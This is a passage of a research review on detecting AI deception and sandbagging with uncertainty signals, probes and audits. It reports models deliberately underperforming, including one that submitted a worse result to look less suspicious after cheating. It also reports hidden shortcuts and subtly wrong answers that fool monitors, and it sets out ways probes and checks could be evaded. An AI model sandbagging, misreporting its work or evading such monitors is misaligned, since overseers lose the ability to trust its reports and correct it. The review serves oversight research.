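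However, a probe could get these scores only by detecting which system prompt preceded the answer. The researchers therefore placed both the true and the false answers after the character's prompt. They also built a test in which the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction. For example, a model asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets answers either "(13)" or "[11]". The table gives the AUROC of three earlier probes and a new one.

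| Probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Right answer disobeys format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, honesty instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| DolusChat | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A score below 0.5 means the probe usually scored the true answer as more suspect than the false one. In the formatting test, the three earlier probes seem to have scored disobedience as dishonesty. Such a probe could flag a model that tells the truth against its instructions and miss one that lies because an operator told it to.

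The DolusChat probe is named after its training data, which pairs honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt. This pairing kept the probe from relying on the prompt, but the probe still confused truth with obedience. Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on simple facts, including cases where the system prompt called for a wrong answer, so its perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising. Its score on the characters is more informative because it wasn't trained on them.

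Other confounds probably remain. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe passed all three tests for specific confounds but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

A probe that seems to detect a model's intentions from its internal state may also rely partly on what the model has written about them. According to *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), a 2025 study by Boxo and colleagues found that the AUROC of sandbagging probes fell from 0.94 to 0.57 on models that never stated their intent in text.

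Hollinsworth and colleagues found signs of the same problem. They gave models hints that led them to change answers they had given ten times out of ten, then asked whether they would have given the same answer without the hint. On every model where they compared detection with and without the reasoning in the conversation, it was better with the reasoning. On those models, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 98% to 100% of the deceptive cases but only 60% to 74% of the honest ones, so some of the improvement may have come from those mentions. Removing the reasoning is a simple way to test for this.

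Fine-tuning can also mislead a probe. Soopal et al. found that probes trained to distinguish a sandbagging model from its original version also flagged 99% of examples from harmlessly fine-tuned models. Cooney et al. and Hollinsworth et al. avoided this problem by comparing lies with honest answers from the same fine-tuned model. An overseer with one suspect model could make the same comparison by including control questions that the model has no apparent reason to lie about.

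## How far uncertainty signals can be changed by training or by the model itself

An uncertainty check works only while its signal correlates with the correctness of the answer, and nothing in the design of a language model guarantees this. Suppose a question has six options and software reports the one to which the model gives the highest probability. The reported answer is the same whether that probability is 0.95 or 0.20, as long as no other option has a higher one. The entropy of the model's distribution over the options can therefore range from 0 to almost ln 6 (about 1.79 nats) without changing the reported answer.

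The answer is harder to separate from the uncertainty signal when the overseer samples repeatedly. Ten samples would all give an answer with a probability of 0.95 about 60% of the time, but they would almost never all give one with a probability of 0.20. So flattening the probabilities makes the samples agree less often, and sharpening them makes the samples agree more often.

A change that affects every answer in the same way does limited damage. If a model reported 95% wherever it used to report 80%, and 90% wherever it used to report 60%, its calibration would change, but its ranking of answers, and therefore its AUROC, would stay the same. The overseer could move the threshold to compensate. Hiding falsehoods requires raising the confidence of false answers more than that of true ones.

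### Outsiders who alter inputs or training

The early evidence comes from image classifiers. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, made tiny changes to photographs without changing the labels the network gave them. The changes lowered the network's confidence in correct labels and raised its confidence in wrong ones. In one example, a network labelled both a real tank and a pair of binoculars as tanks. It was originally more confident about the real tank, but after the changes it was more confident about the binoculars.

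The attack worked on four ways of estimating uncertainty, two of which compare the outputs of several networks or several runs of one network. It also worked when the attacker knew nothing about the network's internals. With the largest changes tested, which were still very small, about 20% of one network's most confident labels were wrong, compared with roughly 22% of all its labels, so choosing the confident ones had become almost useless. An overseer who monitored only accuracy would not have detected the attack.

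The attacker needs to know the right label for each image to decide which way to push the confidence. That makes the attack hard for an outsider to carry out on a large scale. A lying language model wouldn't face this problem, because it must already have the right answer to avoid giving it.

Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, got a similar separation in language models. They gave four open models extra training so that a cue in a multiple-choice question would make the model look unsure without changing its top answer. The cue could be a short inserted phrase, a slight rewording or a prompt in Shakespearean style. The inserted phrase raised uncertainty on every test question for Qwen2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and on 97.2% for Yi 34B. Without a cue, the models behaved normally.

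These percentages count how often uncertainty rose, not by how much. The effect was also less reliable for Mistral on unfamiliar material, where the success rate fell to 76.8% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and to 57.2% on biomedical questions. A cue with no effect would raise the entropy about half the time by chance, so the 57.2% may reflect only a weak effect. The other three models kept high success rates in both tests.

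Zeng and colleagues made a model look more uncertain, which would lead an overseer to distrust answers that may be right. To hide falsehoods, a model would have to look certain when its answers are false, and they didn't test this. There is no obvious technical barrier, since training can sharpen probabilities as well as flatten them. Liu's comparison of Qwen models before and after assistant training suggests that ordinary training already sharpens them. The closest case so far is the Qwen model that gave false answers when the prompt included a woman's name and rated them almost as highly as its correct ones. Its training changed the answers too, so it doesn't cleanly test whether training can change confidence alone.

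### Checking for artificial uncertainty

Some organisations might want their models to look unsure. Rabanser's *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), which includes work from *Confidential Guardian* (2025), considers a dishonest institution that lowers a model's confidence for particular people and then gives that uncertainty as its reason for denying them a service.

The proposed defence has two parts. First, an auditor compares the model's confidence with its accuracy on a reference dataset. Suppose the model reports 55% confidence on 50 reference cases from one group but gets 45 of them right. If its confidence matched its accuracy, it would get about 27 or 28 right, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Second, the institution supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the reported scores came from the deployed model without revealing the model.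 This stops the institution from inventing the scores.

The proof would be less useful against a lying model. If the model itself gives a falsehood a high score, the proof will still correctly confirm that the score came from the model.

The calibration test could catch false confidence as well as false doubt, but only if the reference cases resemble the cases where the confidence is wrong. The models Zeng and colleagues trained would look normal on a reference set without cues. A model that lied only when the overseer couldn't check the answer would look normal on any reference set it recognised as one.

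Rare lies are also hard to detect from average accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 95% of the questions it answers with 95% confidence, then starts lying on a random 1% of them. Its accuracy falls to about 94%. The auditor would need roughly 2,100 reference questions for that drop to be even twice the standard error.

### Training pressure that nobody intended

Training can also weaken a signal by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut here means getting credit for a task without doing it as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

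During the run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the same report's comparison with a similar run without visible reasoning, in which the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty therefore likely caused the change.

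The same thing might happen to uncertainty signals. A model penalized for shortcuts can take fewer of them or mention fewer of them. Similarly, a model penalized for doubtful answers can get more answers right or show less doubt. If nobody can grade the answers, showing less doubt may be easier.

The Google figures offer only an analogy, because they concern written reasoning rather than confidence, entropy or activations. The analogy is closest for stated confidence, which the model also writes as text. A penalty on wording doesn't act directly on the variation between samples or on the activations that a probe reads.

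It might still affect them indirectly. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways written reasoning can become less informative. One is that the same model writes both the reasoning and the graded answer, so pressure on the answer can spread to the reasoning. The same network also produces the token probabilities and activations, so the pressure might spread to those too. Researchers could test this by penalising expressions of doubt in one training run but not in another, then comparing all four kinds of check on the two resulting models.

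Accidental pressure doesn't always do much damage. OpenAI also graded some models' written reasoning by mistake, and after investigating, it concluded that this probably hadn't substantially affected how well overseers could monitor them. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes the evidence as mostly reassuring, removing about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The effect presumably depends on how strong the penalty is and how long it lasts.

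### Can a model move its own signals?

In all the cases so far, someone other than the model changed the signal. To game a probe by itself, a model would need some ability to track and alter its own internal state. Psychologists call these abilities monitoring and control, the two halves of metacognition. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on language models. Some studies report behaviour that resembles human reflection, while others conclude that models are still far from judging their own confidence well.

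Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, tested both abilities directly. They adapted neurofeedback, a method in which a person sees a live score computed from their brain activity and tries to change it. For example, someone afraid of spiders might look at a picture of one and try to lower a "fear score" by imagining a friendlier spider.

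The language-model version works as follows:

1. The researchers choose a direction in the model's activations, meaning a particular weighted sum like the one a linear probe computes.
2. They run the model on many sentences and label each sentence 1 or 0, depending on whether its activations are high or low in that direction.
3. They show the model up to a few hundred of these sentences with their labels, but don't explain what the labels mean.
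4. They then give the model one of three tasks: predict the label of a new sentence, write a sentence that would get a given label, or shift its activations towards a given label while it processes a sentence that the researchers supply.

The sentences described moral and immoral behaviour. One of the chosen directions was a morality probe, trained to separate the two. The others were principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them, and most had no obvious meaning. The models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, learned only from the examples in the prompt.

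Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict the morality labels fastest. It also did fairly well on the directions with the most variation and less well on those with little. In every case, it did much worse than an ideal observer could have with the same information.

The models' control over their activations followed a similar pattern, strongest along the morality direction and weakest along directions with little variation. Their control was also imprecise. Feedback about one high-variation direction often moved activations along that direction less than feedback about another direction did. Li and colleagues conclude that models can report or control only a small part of their activation space.

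The effect was much smaller when the models couldn't write their own text, partly because a model that writes a kind sentence has the activations that go with kind sentences. When the sentence is supplied, the model has to change how it processes words it didn't choose. The models had almost no control over this processing in the early layers.

An invented example shows why the size of the shift matters. Suppose a probe's scores for honest answers and for lies follow bell curves of the same width, and the average lie scores two standard deviations higher than the average honest answer. The table shows what happens if the model can lower the scores of its lies.

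| Shift towards honest scores | AUROC | Lies caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 37% |
| 0.2 standard deviations | 0.90 | 30% |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.76 | 9% |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.50 | 1% |

A slight shift would barely matter, but a shift of one standard deviation would make the probe nearly useless at a strict threshold.

### Why a small controllable part may still matter

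Models can control only a small part of their activations, but that part may include the signals overseers want to read. The direction that models controlled best was a probe for a meaningful property. Confidence and honesty are also meaningful properties, so models might control the directions for them fairly well too. Li and colleagues didn't test this, and they leave confidence judgements to future work. They recommend that overseers monitor directions that are harder for models to control, although these may carry less useful information.

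Control also tended to be stronger in larger models and deeper layers. Llama 3.1 70B could sometimes push its activations along the morality direction beyond their normal range. More capable models might therefore have more control, but the comparison covers only two model families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and both are now old.

However, the models in the experiment had a lot of help, because they received explicit feedback on the direction and an instruction to change it. A model doesn't normally see a probe's scores, so it would have to guess what the probe measures. It could learn more if the overseer revealed the scores or used them in training.

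A model's control over its uncertainty signals also depends on how freely it can choose its words. Li and colleagues expect real situations to fall between their two control tasks, probably closer to the one where the model writes its own text. The position may depend on the format of the question. A model that gives a false year as its whole answer has little choice of words, so it would have to rely mostly on the weaker kind of control. In a long answer, it could surround the false year with true and harmless statements. An overseer who uses a probe might therefore do better to ask for a short answer and score the false claim itself instead of averaging over the whole text.

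### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

To keep a false story consistent, a model may have to work out what the story implies. Its written reasoning could reveal this, and several detectors in earlier sections depended on such evidence. However, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports tests of how well models solve problems without written working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier models. A separate estimate, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, used a broader set of tasks and put the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same forecasters had previously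 expected models to reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade.

Many lies need very little reasoning compared with such problems. GPT-6 Astra could almost certainly work out a company's age from a false founding year without writing down any of the steps. Nobody has measured how much unwritten reasoning a more complicated lie would take.

Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described models' limited control as a safety advantage. Later that year, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had more control over its written reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

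AISI likewise found that recent models were better at leaving out specified content when explicitly told to, although they had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. Its tests don't show how often models do this unprompted. Cheng points out that an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had stronger control than current models, but nobody knew at its release because the test didn't exist yet.

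OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links these trends to ordinary model development. Models that predict text better in their first stage of training are better at reasoning without writing, and some architecture changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The researchers expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent, but they call both abilities imperfect proxies for that difficulty. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) gives another reason for caution, because across 12 models the relationship between control and ease of monitoring depended on the task and on how the researchers measured it.

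None of this shows that a model can change its signs of uncertainty. Unwritten reasoning takes place in the activations, where a probe might still detect it, and a model that can do difficult mathematics without writing out its steps may be unable to predict what a probe would detect. The immediate effect is that when an answer passes an uncertainty check, overseers are less able to confirm the result by reading how the model reached the answer.

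### Which abilities researchers have demonstrated

| Ability | Where researchers have shown it |
|---|---|
| An outsider changes confidence through the input without changing the answer | Image classifiers |
| Training makes a model look unsure on cue without changing its top answer | Four language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions |
| A model trained to give false answers rates them almost as highly as true ones | One Qwen2.5 72B model |
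| A model shifts its activations in a chosen direction, given feedback and an instruction | Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, most strongly for morality |
| A model solves long problems without written reasoning | GPT-6 Astra |
| A model leaves specified content out of its written reasoning when told to | Several recent models |

No model in these cases lowered its signs of uncertainty on its own initiative to get a falsehood accepted. The idea that a model could do this is an inference from several separate results on different models. The feedback experiments used models much weaker than GPT-6 Astra, and the tests on GPT-6 Astra didn't measure control over activations.

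A more direct test would repeat the feedback experiment on a current model, using a confidence or deception probe in place of the morality direction. Researchers would have the model give false answers to questions it can answer correctly. They would then compare the probe's scores when the model receives feedback, when it is told only that a probe exists, and when it is told nothing about the probe. If the scores fell only with feedback, keeping them secret would be an effective defence. If they also fell when the model was told only that the probe exists, keeping the scores secret wouldn't be enough.

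## Deliberate underperformance and faked ignorance

A model can also game an uncertainty check by sandbagging, which van der Weij and colleagues defined in *AI Sandbagging* (2024) as "strategic underperformance on an evaluation". Earlier sections mostly covered whether a check could separate right answers from wrong ones. With sandbagging, the overseer has to distinguish a model that gives wrong answers because it can't do better from one that gives them because it is holding back.

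### Instructed, trained and unprompted cases

Most of the evidence comes from models told to sandbag. Van der Weij and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their scores up on harmless ones. *Playing Dumb* tested frontier models, also told to sandbag, on biosecurity questions in two forms, one worded like an exam question and the other like an ordinary user's question. Accuracy differed by more than 50% between the two. An evaluator could easily notice a gap that large, but a model that sandbagged more carefully would fail the casual version as well.

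Researchers also train models to sandbag, usually by making them "password-locked", which means they do badly unless the prompt contains a particular string. The password lets researchers confirm that the model still has the ability. Van der Weij and colleagues trained models this way on synthetic data, and the models also hid their knowledge on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The model organism that fails maths questions in English, and whose denials the probes rarely caught, was also trained to sandbag.

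Unprompted cases matter most for safety, and there are few clear examples. *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes one apparent case. Mythos Preview used leaked answers to train some unfairly accurate models, then submitted a worse one "so as to appear less suspicious". It underperformed deliberately, but it was hiding a score it had got by cheating, so the case doesn't show a model concealing a real ability.

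In 2025, researchers at Anthropic wrote that people would notice the sandbagging seen in models at the time. They thought that undetected sandbagging would require better planning and more awareness of the situation. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a more recent search. A grader model scored 500 transcripts from chemical and biological tests and 300 from cybersecurity tests for considering or carrying out sandbagging, and none scored above 1 out of 10. Monitoring of the model's use inside the company also found no instances.

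If the grader could recognise sandbagging, finding none in 500 random transcripts would make a sandbagging rate above about 0.6% unlikely. But Anthropic calls the audit lightweight, and the audit can find only sandbagging that leaves signs in the text. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling the content of their written reasoning.

The same system card lists a behaviour called "knowingly failing an evaluation", in which an early version of the model took an unauthorised action in an environment that it apparently represented as fake. Despite its name, this behaviour is not sandbagging.

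### Scoring worse than chance

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem with patients who may be faking an impairment. One method is a multiple-choice test on which anyone could get some answers right by guessing. A patient who scores far below chance has probably recognised the right answers and avoided them.

On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives 25 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.3. A score of 10 is about 3.5 standard deviations below that average, and a guesser would score 10 or less only about once in 7,000 tests. A score of 20 is weak evidence of deliberate underperformance, because a guesser would score 20 or less about 15% of the time.

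The method catches only people who give so many wrong answers that they score below chance. Anyone who picks letters at random will score about 25%, whatever they know. According to *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026), scores below chance are rare even among people who fake, so clinicians combine several tests. With a language model, a below-chance score could also come from a quirk in how it selects options.

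Cacioli tried the method on three small models, using 2,000 ten-option questions from four subjects. The system prompt told the models to underperform deliberately. Guessing would give 10%, and none of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below that. The lowest score was 15.6%. The table shows accuracy on the physics questions.

| Model | Answering normally | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely answer |
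|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 34% | 27% | 3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 27% | 17% | 11% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 26% | 22% | 5% |

Qwen and Phi could avoid correct answers when told to pick the least likely option, but they mostly ignored the instruction to underperform. Llama followed that instruction by favouring two positions in the list, choosing option E 32% of the time and option F 26% of the time. On physics questions where E was correct, telling Llama to underperform raised its accuracy by 33 percentage points.

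Llama's preference for E might have come from how the benchmark arranges its options, so Cacioli rotated them in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), giving each letter different content. Llama chose E 51% of the time before the rotation and 50% after. With the rotated options, it got 72% of questions right when the correct answer was E and 4% when it was A, compared with 38% overall when it answered normally.

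Its choices on individual questions were less consistent. Llama gave the same letter before and after the rotation only 37% of the time, below the 50% threshold that Cacioli had set in advance as evidence of a fixed rule.

Cacioli suggests measuring the entropy of a model's answer letters, which is 1 when the model uses all ten equally. Llama's entropy fell from 0.97 to 0.68 when it was sandbagging. Unlike semantic entropy, this measure compares answers to different questions, so the overseer needs only one answer to each.

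This check is easy to run, but the evidence for it comes from the one model that followed the instruction, and its false alarm rate is unknown. The size of the effect also varied. Llama chose E 32% of the time in the first experiment and 51% in the second, even though the questions and their order were the same. A more capable model could spread its wrong answers evenly across the options, and Cacioli expects the check to become less useful as models become more sophisticated.

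### Failing the same way each time

Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues look for a different sign of faking in *Same Question, Different Lies*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They compare a sandbagging model to an employee who pretends to struggle to avoid extra work. An employee who is really struggling has trouble with the same things every time, but one who is pretending has to decide each time where to hold back, and those decisions may be inconsistent.

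Their test, Cross-Context Consistency (C³), applies this idea by asking a question in several wordings. (Wu and colleagues' C3 is a different test.) The simplest version converts each response into an embedding and averages the cosine distances between pairs of embeddings. The distance is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction, and a high average suggests sandbagging. The test needs no examples of sandbagging and no access to the model's internals.

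A model that can't do long division might go wrong at the same step however someone words the problem, but one that is only pretending might fail differently each time, for example by dropping a digit, then misreading the question, then claiming not to know the method.

This need not contradict semantic entropy, which treats variation as a sign of real ignorance, because the two checks measure different kinds of variation. Semantic entropy repeats one prompt and counts how many different meanings the answers have. C³ changes the prompt and measures how much the text of the responses differs. Semantic entropy is also meant to separate ignorance from knowledge, while C³ is meant to separate real ignorance from faked ignorance.

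A model that doesn't know someone's birthday may give three different dates, so its semantic entropy is high. But the embeddings of the three responses may be close together because each one just states a date, so C³ could correctly classify the ignorance as real. The table shows the expected readings if both checks worked as intended.

| What the model does | Semantic entropy | C³ distance |
|---|---|---|
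| Knows the answer and gives it | Low | Low |
| Doesn't know and guesses | High | Low |
| Knows, but fails in a different way each time | High | High |
| Knows, but always gives the same false answer | Low | Low |

These readings follow from the reasoning behind the two checks, and researchers could test them by computing both checks on the same responses. If the readings hold, a high distance is useful evidence of faking, but a faking model would still produce a low distance if it kept to a fixed false answer or imitated a weaker model closely enough to copy its stable weaknesses.

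### A lie detector that recognised the model

In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained a classifier on embeddings of honest and deceptive text, then used it to detect sandbagging. It caught 89% of the sandbagged responses when the test mixed responses from different models, but only 2% when the honest and sandbagged responses came from the same model.

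The classifier had learned to recognise which model wrote the text. If most deceptive examples come from one model and most honest ones from another, a classifier can succeed by detecting differences in style. This classifier could even separate the honest answers of two models.

Lin and colleagues found a related problem with trusted monitoring, in which a model that the overseer trusts rates how suspicious each answer is. The ratings had a correlation of −0.66 with correctness, so wrong answers tended to be rated as more suspicious. A monitor like that would also give high ratings to an honest model that isn't very good. The researchers recommend comparing responses from the same model, controlling for correctness, and checking that a detector flags nothing when every response is honest.

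C³ caught 67% of the sandbagging at a false-positive rate of 5%. If 50 of 1,000 responses were sandbagged, it would catch about 34 of them and raise about 48 false alarms, so roughly four in ten flags would be correct. Flags this accurate are useful as a reason to investigate further, but the researchers still consider detection an open problem.

### A contest between sandbaggers and auditors

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a study by AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, is the most thorough test so far. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests. The blue team didn't know how the red team had made the models, but could compare each one with Llama 3.1 8B, which it knew to be honest.

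Two of the five models were password-locked. The red team had to show that each of these scored at least ten percentage points higher on some test with its password than without it. The red team could also give any of the five odd but harmless habits, to see whether the blue team would mistake them for sandbagging.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The table shows the blue team's estimated probability that each model was sandbagging.

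| Model | What it was | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest copy of Llama 3.1 8B, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. The rules probably encouraged the team to exaggerate its estimates, since winning required assigning at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every honest model. Even so, in its first-phase report the team recommended Cedar as the only model fit for deployment.

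The study covered ten detection methods. The researchers started or expanded their tests of the four marked with an asterisk only after the teams had revealed the answers, which makes success easier.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Missed Cedar and cast suspicion on honest models |
| Trying different prompts | Often helped honest models as much as sandbaggers |
| Having the model write the user's messages* | Revealed no more about sandbaggers than about honest models |
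| Deception probes | Gave high scores to Cedar but failed on Oak |
| Probes trained on prompted sandbagging* | About as useful as the deception probes |
| Adding noise to the weights* | Small and unreliable differences |
| Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features* | Some suspicious features, but no clear verdict |
| Training on one example from the same test | Restored the performance of both sandbaggers |
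| Training on an example from a different test | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
| Training the model not to refuse requests | No improvement |

Methods that used only the models' text failed mainly because the red team had trained Cedar to imitate Llama 3.1 8B, so its mistakes looked like those of a weaker model. Cedar would probably have passed an audit like the one Anthropic ran on Mythos 5.1. In an earlier practice game, one sandbagger had learned from examples written under instructions to underperform, and some of its mistakes were obviously deliberate. The blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers in that game and accused no honest model.

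False alarms were just as much of a problem. The blue team found Yew's failures suspicious because they expected a larger model to do better, but Yew was the same model as their honest reference, with extra layers that did nothing. Prompts that should have made no difference, including Bible verses, sometimes raised the scores of honest models.

Asking the models directly doesn't help much either. Cooney and colleagues later asked Cedar and other models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Cedar denied being password-locked. The ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, from which the red team had made Cedar, falsely answered yes to three questions, and Llama 3.1 8B to six.

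The probes came closer, with higher scores for Cedar than for the honest reference model on many of the tests. After the game, the researchers found that the scores also fell when they gave Cedar its password, and that Cedar making fewer mistakes didn't fully explain the drop. But during the game, the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them. Double negatives also raised the scores, and the team had no good way to correct for this. For Oak, the scores were no higher when the model was sandbagging than when the password was present.

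This fits the gap between prompted and trained lies in the earlier probe experiments. *White Box Control at UK AISI* reports that deception probes performed very well throughout on models told to sandbag, while a model that read the written reasoning did worse on harder tasks. The auditing game also didn't test the worst case for probes, because its rules barred the red team from training models to defeat them.

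Training on a single correct example worked best. The blue team took one transcript in which a stronger model solved a problem from the test, then trained the suspect model on it repeatedly. Cedar improved by roughly as much as it had been holding back, or more. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges, but the researchers later found that it raised Oak's score on them by about 35 percentage points.

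Oak's password raised the same score by only 13 points, so training did more than undo the sandbagging. Some honest models also improved. Baobab gained ten points on difficult science questions, and the reference model gained ten on a reasoning test. An evaluator who saw a ten-point gain therefore couldn't tell whether the model had been hiding an ability or had just needed an example.

### Adding noise to the weights

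Tice and colleagues proposed in 2024 that evaluators could expose sandbagging by adding a little random noise to a model's weights and running the test again. Noise usually lowers the score of a model that isn't sandbagging. In a sandbagging model, it may disrupt whatever causes the underperformance before it does much harm to the model's ability, so the score can go up.

The evaluator tries several noise levels and calculates

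improvement ratio = best accuracy with noise / accuracy without noise.

A model that scores 40% normally and 50% at the best noise level has a ratio of 1.25.

Taylor and colleagues used a variant of this method after the auditing game. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tests where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 on tests where it was performing well. Cedar reached 1.25 on two tests, but it also improved with noise when it had its password and wasn't sandbagging. Models that had only been told to sandbag typically reached about 2. This is another case where a method worked much better on prompted than on trained behaviour.

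Small ratios are also hard to interpret because the evaluator keeps the best result from several noisy runs, which will often beat the original score by luck. Ruling out luck takes many repetitions, which require a lot of compute for long tasks.

### Drawing out ability instead of detecting concealment

Taylor and colleagues conclude that, for now, developers should concentrate on removing sandbagging rather than detecting it. A detector can fail by missing a sandbagger or by accusing an honest model. Training that draws out a model's full ability fails only if the model still underperforms afterward. If the training also improves an honest model, the evaluator gets a better estimate of what that model can do.

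This works for measuring ability, but it doesn't tell the evaluator whether the model had been hiding anything, so Taylor and colleagues want research on detection to continue. Evidence of deliberate sandbagging would call for a different response than evidence that the model needed an example.

The approach also requires a correct example from the test in question. An example from a related test isn't enough, since training Oak on other tasks did not change its sandbagging on hacking challenges. For open-ended research, there may be no correct example to train on. Developers could use reinforcement learning instead, but they would need a reliable way to judge the results, and there would be nothing to reward if the model never performed well. A model might also perform well whenever it suspected it was in training and continue to sandbag elsewhere.

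It is unclear whether real sandbaggers would be easier or harder to detect and unlock than Cedar and Oak. Password-locked models may be unusually easy to unlock, because they have no goal that gives them a reason to resist. They may also be unusually hard to detect from their text, because training gave them a rule for when to fail, so they don't have to reason about it. In a post about the study, the researchers add that such training might leave unusually strong traces in the activations, which would make probes look better than they are. The final game had only two sandbaggers, both made from the same original model, and one blue team, so it can't provide reliable error rates.

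### Harmful requests and subtly wrong answers

Some models give deliberately bad answers without being trained or told to. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (ICLR 2026) reports that some frontier models, instead of refusing harmful requests, gave answers that sounded harmful but contained subtle errors or were otherwise harmless in practice. More capable models were better at this, but the tendency to do it varied unpredictably, even within one model family, and the researchers found no apparent cause.

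These answers fooled every output-based monitor the researchers tested. Such monitors judge whether a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's safeguards, has succeeded. They counted the fake answers as successes, so the benchmarks made the models look more dangerous than they were. If an evaluator instead tested whether the instructions work, the answers would fail, and the evaluator might make the opposite mistake of concluding that the model lacked the knowledge to give correct ones.

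The models here seem to have been trying to avoid harm, and there is no sign that they were trying to influence their evaluations. The effect on a test of a dangerous ability could still be the same as sandbagging.

Linear probes reliably detected the dishonest answers. The researchers checked the probes on questions with verifiable answers. They also used the probes' directions to steer the models, shifting the activations along a direction to see whether the behaviour changed. Steering provides evidence that a probe has found something that influences the model's answers, whereas a high detection score could come from an incidental difference such as Baobab's double negatives.

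## What uncertainty checks can support in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) and *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI developers write them too.

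Suppose a hospital wants a language model to answer nurses' questions about drug doses. The claim might be that at most one in a thousand of the unreviewed answers that nurses receive is wrong. The evidence might be a test in which pharmacists checked several thousand answers. The argument has to explain why the test results should hold on the ward, where the questions are different and nobody checks most of the answers.

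A developer might use uncertainty checks to support any of three claims:

- the checks flag the mistakes a model makes out of ignorance;
- the model isn't knowingly giving false answers;
- a low score on a test means the model has little ability.

### Flagging honest mistakes

This claim is the easiest to support because it matches the purpose of most of the checks. The developer needs to know what share of accepted answers are wrong, at the threshold in use and on the kind of questions users ask. If pharmacists check 300 randomly chosen accepted answers and find no errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are wrong. To lower that limit to 0.1%, they would need to check about 3,000 and again find no errors.

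Current results support only modest versions of the claim. In the test of an automated gate described earlier, 5% of the answers that passed without review were wrong. That might be good enough for sorting customer emails, but not for drug doses. A stricter threshold would catch more of these errors, but not all of them, because models repeat some honest mistakes every time they are asked the same question.

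The hospital could also make a broader claim about errors of any cause. In a random audit against outside facts, pharmacists would count deliberate falsehoods along with honest mistakes, so they wouldn't have to work out why an answer was wrong. This works if the model can't tell which answers they will check, but it would probably miss very rare lies. If a model lied once in 100,000 answers, an audit of 3,000 would have only a 3% chance of including the lie.

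### Two hopes for lie detectors

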